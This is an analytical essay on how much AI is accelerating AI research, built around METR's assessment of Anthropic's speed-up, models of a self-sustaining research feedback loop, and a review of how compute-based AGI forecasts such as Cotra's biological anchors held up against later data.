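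Kwa (2026), a note by a METR researcher that some of his colleagues dispute, argues that the eightfold figure still implies a large gain in research output. If each line of code is as good as before, a researcher's total output more than doubles in every standard model he tried. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time, and research needs code and other work in fixed proportion, the researcher could only double both even if coding took no time, so an eightfold rise in useful code would be impossible. If code can partly substitute for other work (the ρ = 0 case with equal weights), eight times the code yields √8, or about 2.8, times the research.

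This depends mostly on the assumption about quality. One objection in the discussion of Kwa's note is that teams can now try out more ideas in code but find good ones about as often as before.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that a claimed fourfold productivity gain is very unlikely. It takes the claim to mean that Anthropic would be equally happy to keep its AI systems or to lose them and have staff who did four hours' work in every hour, including meetings and thinking.

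### METR's assessment of Anthropic

None of these figures measures how fast the models improve. The best outside evidence on that is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November 2026. METR's staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

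METR's list of what it could see, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute, headcount, spending on AI agents and records of efficiency gains in pre-training and reinforcement learning. METR also interviewed key staff, in about 15 interviews. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that METR worked from records and did not try the unreleased models itself.

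For its main measurement, METR used Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores grew 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Most of the METR team concluded that in October 2026 the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

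Unreleased models affect this result. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, with training runs that ended between July and October 2026. Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had given a speed-up of 1.7, and METR's figure is higher because it includes newer internal models. Mowshowitz notes that the public models alone could also be explained by a single jump at Claude Mythos, with no lasting change of pace. The later models make that explanation harder to defend.

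METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Compute could still account for much of the progress while growing at its old rate, and the finding does not cover the compute used for experiments or for running Claude as an assistant.

METR guesses that AI causes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. On the central estimate, the pace rose by 90 per cent, so AI assistance would account for about 70 percentage points of the rise and everything else for 20. METR calls the guess substantially uncertain and thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share. One researcher said that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

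In informal Slack polls, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic's use of a staff survey in an earlier risk report because of the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing.

Even a true twelvefold gain in labour would be compatible with overall progress only doubling in pace. Suppose growth in compute supplied half of the earlier progress, as Ho and colleagues estimate for the frontier, and still supplies the same amount. Twelve times the labour, with experiment compute fixed, would then multiply the overall pace by 2.2 at ρ = 0, 2.0 at ρ = −0.2 and 1.4 at ρ = −1. Experiment compute was probably growing, so we can't infer ρ from these figures.

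METR also saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks in algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data over the next 12 months. This is only modest evidence against a ceiling close to today's level of labour, because METR's view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the work and it isn't confident in its final view.

### How far to trust the doubling

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. According to Brinsa, other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed give speed-ups from 1.1 (almost no speed-up) to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well.

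The baseline may also be too low. When models from all developers are included, the speed-up falls from 1.9 to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may understate what they could do, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. If the true speed-up is 1.4, the baseline would have to be about a quarter too low to produce the measured 1.9. The lower figure is also more consistent with the steady growth in Epoch AI's public index since 2024.

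The index is also limited to tasks that a computer or a language model can grade. METR has cautioned, according to Scripps News, that the acceleration might not extend to "messy" tasks. Much of research is messy, including choosing what to try next.

METR also lists reasons it could have erred in the other direction. These include signs that some growth rates have risen further recently and evidence that the index has at times understated real-world impact, according to uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German version of METR's summary.

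Readers can't assess most of this themselves, because Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. Researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret much of the hidden evidence, which had several plausible explanations. The public figure of 1.9 is therefore only part of METR's case.

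### What Anthropic and others had expected

Anthropic's public risk report in August said AI had significantly sped up the company's research, but by less than a factor of two. A private version was less definite, Brinsa reports. Its central estimate was just under 2 and more likely too high than too low, but it said a figure above 2 was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report, and judged that the public version understated the acceleration overall.

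Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of METR's conclusions. In a statement carried in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that AI was making the company's research faster but that the size of the effect was hard to pin down. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details are commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster. He promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis in the following weeks.

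Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to thezvi. METR's central estimate is well above that. His error may be smaller than it looks, because METR's estimate is for October, when the effect was probably larger than the year's average, and its lower figure of 1.3 equals the top of his range. METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration either. Mowshowitz was surprised mainly that others were surprised, since the companies had been reporting something similar for months.

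Ajeya Cotra of METR read the report as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy. Mowshowitz went further and wrote that a naive extrapolation puts full automation of AI research less than a year away. METR's findings describe an earlier stage. Staff said that AI mostly speeds up research by assisting people, but that there are some signs fully autonomous contributions will soon matter more.

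### Whether the acceleration can sustain itself

A doubled pace can come from a feedback loop that is still too weak to keep itself going. Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration self-sustaining if progress would keep speeding up with human labour, training compute and other outside inputs held fixed. In their baseline model, better algorithms affect further research in two ways. They change how hard the next improvement is to find, and they produce more capable AI, which helps with the search. The condition is

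ε₁ + ε₂ × ε₃ > 1.

Each ε is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1 per cent. ε₁ is for the direct effect of algorithmic efficiency on the flow of new improvements, ε₂ is for the effect of AI capability on that flow, and ε₃ is for the effect of efficiency on capability.

Suppose ε₁ is 0.5 and the product of the other two is 0.3, for a total of 0.8. When efficiency doubles, the flow of improvements rises by a factor of 2^0.8, or 1.74. Because that is less than double, the growth rate falls to 87 per cent of what it was, and it keeps falling with each doubling. If the product were 0.6, the total would be 1.1, and the growth rate would rise by 7 per cent with each doubling.

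Using existing data, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the condition holds if each one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index makes AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. They put the actual return since coding agents appeared at around 9 per cent per point, based on reported gains among engineers. Over 15 points, about a year's progress at recent rates, 9 per cent per point compounds to a 3.6-fold productivity gain and 15 per cent to about 8-fold, so the loop could be powerful and still fall well short of the condition.

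The paper calls this a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and it has the same weaknesses as the self-reported productivity it relies on. It also predates METR's assessment by seven weeks. But the two are compatible, because Anthropic's pace doubled while its compute was still growing, and the condition assumes that such inputs stay fixed. Cunningham and colleagues think the return has been rising and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. It could also end if experiments, data or human judgement became the limit.

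Full automation would not guarantee one either, since improvements may become harder to find faster than AI researchers get better at finding them. In *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, Redwood Research guesses that a company at that point could run the equivalent of a million excellent human researchers. Its median estimate for the following year is about five years of progress at the earlier pace. If growth in compute kept supplying half a year's worth, research would have to supply the other four and a half years' worth, nine times its old output. For a company that started with 1,000 researchers, that is close to the table's figure for ρ = −0.2. Even this forecast of very fast progress therefore implies that a thousandfold increase in labour raises research output only about ninefold.

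## How compute-based forecasts fared and what a surprise should change

Nobody can yet check a forecast about the year after full automation. Older forecasts based on compute are easier to check, because most of them multiply a few inputs and there are now several years of data on each. One bad input can make a forecast miss badly, so it helps to check the inputs separately.

### Cotra's biological anchors

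Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wrote the best-known forecast of this kind in 2020. She estimated how much compute it would take to train artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI at least as capable as a person, and how quickly developers were gaining compute, then calculated when they would have enough. She based the required amount on comparisons with biology, which she called anchors. One started from the computing capacity of the human brain, and another from all the calculation in animal brains during evolution. Her weighted average of the anchors gave a median date of about 2053.

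The blogger Scott Alexander compared Cotra's inputs with later data in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). He drew on *Takeoff Speeds Update*, John Crox's 2025 revision of a successor model by Tom Davidson, who had added the possibility that AI speeds up AI research. Alexander judged that Cotra and Davidson came close on how fast companies would raise their spending and how fast compute would get cheaper, but ignored the growing length of training runs. Their big error, he thought, was underestimating software progress. They put it at about 30 per cent a year, while Epoch AI later estimated 200 per cent, which means tripling each year.

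Cotra had started mainly from the AlexNet study, which found a 1.7-fold yearly gain in image recognition. She then lowered the figure, reasoning that researchers can aim directly at a narrow benchmark but not at a kind of model that didn't exist yet. She also wrote that she had spent less time on this input than on any other.

Davidson's model had effective compute growing about 2.5-fold a year, according to Crox, while the later data showed 10.7-fold growth. If software accounted for a factor of 1.3 in the model's 2.5, physical compute accounted for a factor of about 1.9. Alexander writes that the forecasters expected 3.6-fold growth, but his own breakdown lists 3.6 as the later figure for physical compute alone. The table shows the effect of correcting one input at a time, starting in 2020 and using Alexander's rough estimate that AGI was twelve orders of magnitude away.

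| Inputs | Yearly growth in effective compute | Years to cover the distance | Date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 2.5 times | 30 | 2050 |
| Software at the AlexNet study's own rate | 3.2 times | 24 | 2044 |
| Physical compute corrected | 4.7 times | 18 | 2038 |
| Software corrected | 5.8 times | 16 | 2036 |
| Both corrected | 10.7 times | 12 | 2032 |

Software was the larger error, as Alexander says, but only slightly. Modest shortfalls in spending, prices and the length of training runs multiply, and together they moved the date almost as much. Cotra's decision to lower the AlexNet figure moved her forecast by about six years. She gave less than a 10 per cent chance to a date as early as today's typical forecast. Alexander agrees with a critic, Marius Hobbhahn, that she was overconfident because she entered growth rates as single values instead of ranges.

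### Was the compute requirement wrong too?

*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* argues that estimating the required compute is the hard part, and that Cotra got it seriously wrong. Averaging several estimates helps if each is a noisy measurement of the same thing, but not if the method behind them has little connection with reality. Over 90 per cent of the evolutionary anchor was calculation by nematodes (tiny worms), and the essay takes this as a sign that the method had gone wrong. Alexander had already argued that the extreme anchors roughly cancel out, and that the result hardly changes if you keep only the most plausible one, a human brain that has to handle tasks of hours to days.

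Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422* reports a more specific weakness in Cotra's forecast, found by David Schneider-Joseph, a reader of Alexander's blog. Cotra had to guess how much less efficient the learning algorithms of 2020 were than the brain. She chose about 2.5 orders of magnitude, give or take one, partly by comparing dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Those comparisons would have given much the same answer 20 years earlier or later, although algorithms changed enormously in between. So even a forecaster with the right rate of software progress could have started with the wrong estimate of how efficient algorithms were in 2020.

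Crox's results suggest that the compute requirement mattered a great deal. Alexander says that Davidson's model gives 2030 once Crox enters Epoch AI's numbers, but Crox also lowered the requirement. Epoch AI's numbers alone moved full automation of the economy from 2040 to late 2034. Crox also judged that the models of late 2024 could already automate about 2.5 per cent of AI research tasks, which implied that much less additional compute was needed. This cut the effective compute required 5,000-fold, from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP, and by itself moved the date to 2032. The two changes together gave late 2028, and the average across Crox's scenarios was 2030.

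The 2.5 per cent figure is uncertain. Crox admits that it is hard to ground in data and relies on METR's early tests of research engineering. The corrected date therefore depends on a guess about as uncertain as the one it replaced, and since AGI hasn't arrived, nobody can confirm 2030 either. But effective compute did grow far faster than Cotra and Davidson assumed.

One commenter on Alexander's Astral Codex Ten review suspected that social pressure had shaped the result, and that a higher software figure would have led Cotra to adjust something else until the date looked respectable. Alexander replied that she had practically only one study to work from, so she had little freedom to choose the figure. The commenter pointed out that when Cotra moved her median to 2040 in 2022, she listed about five changes, and none was simply a higher rate of software progress. Motives are hard to test,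 but a model with this many adjustable inputs can support a wide range of dates.

### Forecasts that expected bigger training runs

Epoch AI's *AI progress is about to speed up*, published in early 2025, attributed the apparent lull since GPT-4 to a lack of larger training runs. It expected the next generation of models to use around 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than ten times GPT-4's compute. It also assumed that software efficiency doubled every five months, which is at the high end of the estimates. At that rate, a tenfold increase in compute is equivalent to 17 months of software progress. Adding the ten months of ordinary software progress left in 2025 gave 27 months of progress by the end of the year, more than all the progress since GPT-4.

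Index scores that Epoch AI published later can be used to check the forecast. The top score rose 16.5 points in about two years, from 126.2 for GPT-4 to 142.7 for o1, the best model when the article came out. It then rose another 12.4 points in ten months, reaching 155.1 by the end of 2025. Progress did speed up, from about 8 points a year to about 15, but the total gain was smaller than the article had forecast.

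The article's explanation for the speed-up was much less accurate than its forecast. Grok 4 did use a huge amount of compute, but most leading models up to September 2025 had used less than three times as much as GPT-4, and GPT-5 probably used less than GPT-4.5. Most of the acceleration must have come from other sources, chiefly reasoning training and longer answers, so the fairly good forecast shouldn't be counted as a success for scaling up training runs.

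The article also predicted that mathematics and programming would advance quickly, while coherent work on long tasks would stay out of reach for at least another two years. The second prediction was too cautious, at least for software. METR's time horizon estimates rose from about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 within a year, though the second figure is very uncertain.

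Ryan Greenblatt's May 2025 review of trends for Redwood Research put more weight on methods. He expected training compute to grow 3.5-fold a year "or possibly much lower", below the historical trend, because developers couldn't keep making their training runs longer. He thought they might even shorten them, since a long run can't use improvements that researchers find after it starts. He believed that most of the previous two years' progress had come from better methods, and that a new model trained with only GPT-4's compute would not be much worse than o3.

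Greenblatt's forecast has held up well so far, though its wide ranges made that easier. GPT-5's modest training run fits it, and no run larger than Grok 4's is publicly known. Spending on compute has kept growing quickly, but that money also pays for experiments and for serving customers. Greenblatt left open whether progress would slow substantially once reinforcement learning had used up the spare compute.

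Expert forecasts in surveys have also tended to be too low. The Forecasting Research Institute, which polls AI specialists and practised forecasters, said in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. When a survey collects only predicted scores or dates, readers can't tell which input the experts had wrong, so they get little guidance on what to change.

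Some forecasts were too fast. Crox's aggressive scenario, which he offered as the edge of a plausible range, had the whole economy automated in 2026, and his central one put full automation in 2027 or 2028. Epoch AI's *Publications* records that in November 2026 the institute tested six models on tasks from its own staff's work, and none met its standard for an employee, including the two at the top of its index. The updated forecasting model also had a typical 2025 system using ten times GPT-4's compute, which was more than GPT-5 used. Compute-based forecasters have missed in both directions, and the size of the largest training runs has been one of the harder inputs to predict, even a year ahead.

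### Splitting a surprise into its parts

A simple formula helps show what a surprise should change. If each tenfold increase in effective compute adds the same number of points to the capabilities index, then

G = s × (c + a),

where G is the gain in points per year and s is the gain from a tenfold increase in effective compute. The letter c stands for the orders of magnitude by which physical compute grows each year, and a for the orders of magnitude added by software progress. Fivefold growth in compute makes c equal to 0.7, since log 5 = 0.7. Tenfold software progress makes a equal to 1, and threefold makes it 0.48.

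The index has recently risen by about 14 points a year. Suppose compute grew fivefold a year over the same period. Each row of the table then explains the 14 points equally well. The last two columns show the yearly gain if compute growth fell while software progress stayed the same.

| Software progress per year | Points per tenfold increase (s) | Share of gain from compute | Gain if compute grows 2.5-fold | Gain if compute stops growing |
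| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 times | 14.0 | 70% | 9.8 | 4.2 |
| 3 times | 11.9 | 59% | 10.4 | 5.7 |
| 10 times | 8.2 | 41% | 11.5 | 8.2 |
| 50 times | 5.8 | 29% | 12.2 | 9.9 |

Two people can therefore see the same 14-point gain and reach very different beliefs about compute. One thinks software progress is threefold a year and each tenfold increase in effective compute adds about 12 points. The other thinks software progress is tenfold a year and each tenfold increase adds about 8. Their forecasts differ little if compute growth halves, but a lot if it stops.

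Someone who expected 8 points a year, the pace before 2024, and was surprised by 14 could explain the difference in several ways. If they are sure that s is 8, they must conclude that software progress rose from twofold to elevenfold a year. If they are sure that software progress is threefold a year, they must conclude that s rose from 6.8 to 11.9. They could also conclude that the compute that mattered, such as compute for reinforcement learning, grew faster than the total. The size of the surprise doesn't show which explanation is right, so they need evidence on each input.

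The most useful comparisons are between models from one developer that differ mainly in compute. For example, xAI said that Grok 3 used 10 to 15 times as much compute as Grok 2. The index rose from 130.8 for Grok 2 to 139.1 for Grok 3, which is 7 or 8 points per tenfold increase in compute. Compute alone probably contributed less than that, because xAI was also catching up with other companies' methods, as Epoch AI notes.

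The evidence from Meta's models is mixed. Llama 3.1 ranges from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters, with every size trained on the same amount of text, so the largest model took about 50 times as much compute as the smallest. It scores 13.6 points higher, which is again about 8 points per tenfold increase in compute. A line through the four Llama 2 models is steeper, at about 13 points per tenfold increase if their compute grew in proportion to their size, but scores for models that old are very uncertain. On balance, these comparisons favour a value near 8, which would imply software progress of around tenfold a year.

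Direct estimates of software progress are often lower. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three in which the compute needed for a given result halves every six to eight months, which is roughly three- to fourfold software progress a year. With threefold software progress, fivefold compute growth and a value of 8, the formula gives only 9.4 points a year, leaving about 4.6 points of the actual yearly gain unexplained. Tenfold software progress would explain the gap and is within the range of published estimates, but there are other possible explanations.

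### What may be inflating the pace

A one-off gain looks like a faster trend if the chart starts just before it. Between June 2024 and June 2026, the best score on the index rose from 130.0 to 162.5, or about 16 points a year. Reasoning training, which Epoch AI estimated was equivalent to roughly a tenfold increase in training compute, arrived within that period. At 8 points per tenfold increase, it would account for 8 of the 32.5 points, leaving about 12 a year. A forecaster who extrapolated the full rate for three more years would add about 12 points by assuming that the one-off gain recurs.

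Longer training runs are a one-off of the same kind. In Greenblatt's account, compute grew 4.5-fold a year instead of 3.5-fold partly because each run lasted longer than the one before. The effect is small, about 1 point a year on the index. Reinforcement learning's start from almost nothing was a larger one-off, and it partly answers Patel's question about why progress hadn't slowed.

Subtracting every one-off gain would be a mistake, though, because new ones keep arriving. Greenblatt observed that METR's trend stayed surprisingly smooth even as the main source of gains shifted from pre-training to reasoning, and he suspects that in many industries separate improvements average out into a steady trend. A forecaster who excludes the gains from reasoning training from the past trend has to explain why nothing similar will happen in the next three years.

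Some of the unexplained points may also come from developers training for the skills that benchmarks test. In the thread by Tremlett and Ord, Ord says this has made scores less representative of other skills than they were before reasoning models.

Suppose that a fifth of the 14 points came from this kind of targeted practice. General capability would then have grown by 11.2 points a year, and with s = 8, the implied software progress would fall from elevenfold to fivefold. A modest bias in the benchmark has such a large effect because the estimate is an exponential of the score. Epoch AI's trial with its own office work suggests that the index misses something, but it doesn't show how much of the yearly gain is affected.

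The size of the surprise also depends on the measure used. Epoch AI found that progress on its own index sped up by about 90 per cent in 2024, but progress on METR's time horizon sped up by only 40 per cent. The measures themselves can also change. In November 2026, Epoch AI rebuilt its index on a Bayesian statistical model, which gives better-justified error margins. Scores from before and after the change may not be exactly comparable, and a forecaster who mixes them could mistake the revision for a change in AI progress.

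Forecasts can also easily count the same growth twice. Training compute grows partly because chips get cheaper, so starting from fivefold growth and then adding a separate gain for better chips counts the chips twice. Effective compute already includes software progress, so adding that progress again has the same effect. Longer reasoning can count as extra inference compute or as part of the gain from better training, but counting it as both makes the total too high. Bought data is a harder case, because a forecast that lists spending on data counts that money twice if its software estimate also includes better data.

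A forecast also needs a rate of software progress that matches its question. The post *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually Be 60× per Year* estimates how fast later developers can reproduce a capability with less compute. A commenter objected that the result depended mainly on Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers are widely thought to have used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Sixtyfold a year may well be a fair estimate of how quickly others can match an inefficiently trained model, but using it in a formula for the best models would make compute look almost irrelevant.

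### Ord's case for a slowdown

Ord (2025) concluded in *How well does RL scale?* that compute will deliver less progress than people had expected and that AGI is likely to take longer, because reinforcement learning pays off mostly through longer reasoning. In a discussion with readers in February 2026, he said he expected the "tail-wind" from growing compute, which has driven much of AI progress since 2020, to become about half as strong. He expected a bit of a slowdown in 2026 and "appreciable slowing in 2027+".

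He gave several reasons for the delay. He thought developers could still increase reinforcement learning compute about tenfold before it matched pre-training, and tenfold again after that, since the GPT-4.5 run showed that they had the capacity. New chips were arriving, and engineers could still improve the methods. METR's time horizons might keep rising in any case, because the measure takes little account of the cost of running a model. Beyond that, he saw each source of progress running out. Good text for pre-training was getting scarce, reinforcement learning was inefficient, and customers would pay only so much for long answers.

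A commenter on the post *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* argues that capability would still grow immensely even if investment in AI stopped rising as a share of the economy. Software improving threefold a year and hardware improving 1.4-fold a year would together multiply effective compute by ten every 1.6 years. This is a fair objection to the view that progress will stop, which Ord doesn't hold. The formula, with the values of s from the earlier table, shows roughly what each position implies for the index.

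| Scenario | Points a year, if software progress is threefold | Points a year, if software progress is tenfold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recent trend continues | 14 | 14 |
| Compute's contribution halves, as Ord expects | 9.8 | 11.1 |
| Compute grows only as fast as hardware improves | 7.4 | 9.4 |

The commenter's own scenario is therefore slower than Ord's. With the commenter's figure of threefold software progress, the pace would fall by nearly half. At 8 or 9 points a year, both sides could believe they had been right, one because progress had slowed and the other because it was still fast by any historical standard.

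The index showed no sign of a slowdown up to September 2026. The best score rose from 155.1 in December to 166 for GPT-6 Astra, again about 15 points a year. This hardly counts against Ord, who expected little change so soon. Even an appreciable slowdown will take time to detect, because Epoch AI's margin of error for a leading model is about 3 points in either direction. If the rate fell from 14 points a year to 11, the best score would take two years to fall 6 points behind the earlier trend.

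Ord's view is harder to test because he accepts that a new way of using compute might take over when the current ones run out. Long-run progress would then be a series of stacked S-curves, as happened with Moore's law. If the index were still rising by 14 points a year in 2028, he could be wrong about the current methods, or right about them and surprised by a new one. We would need to know where the gains came from to tell which.

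### The case for steady or faster progress

Greenblatt also expects compute growth to slow, but later. He estimated in 2025 that AI chips already used about 15 per cent of the world's capacity to make advanced chips. That left room for fewer than three doublings before further growth would require new factories, and he guessed that this limit, or a shortage of investment, would slow compute growth by around 2029. He expects AI progress to slow perhaps two or three years after compute growth does, so the effect might not appear until after 2030. The years from 2027 to 2030 should therefore be a fairly good test between his forecast and Ord's.

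Progress could also speed up without any change in compute growth if AI systems improve the methods faster than people did. Greenblatt forecast a modest effect in 2026, and METR estimated that Anthropic's recent pace was about twice its earlier one. A doubling sustained across the industry would mean the index rising by 28 points a year. The formula implies that, if compute still grows fivefold a year, software progress would have to go from threefold to 45-fold a year, or from tenfold to 500-fold.

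Those numbers are large enough to be some evidence against a lasting doubling, unless s itself has risen. But Davidson's model predicts a jump like this close to full automation. In Crox's central run, algorithmic efficiency improves by six or seven orders of magnitude within about two years. If such a jump begins, the index should accelerate while physical compute does not, and the gains should appear on office work and other tasks that developers haven't trained for.

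Disclosures from AI companies would settle more of this than another year of scores. A company could train a small model with its newest methods and GPT-4's compute, as in Greenblatt's thought experiment, and publish the result. If the model came close to the current best, most of the recent gain came from methods. If it fell far short, compute still matters more than GPT-5's modest training run suggests. Companies could also report how much compute their recent models used, because the fivefold growth assumed above may be wrong for 2026. If training compute had stayed flat, a value of 8 for s would imply software progress of more than fiftyfold a year, and the 14 points would be a surprise about methods alone.
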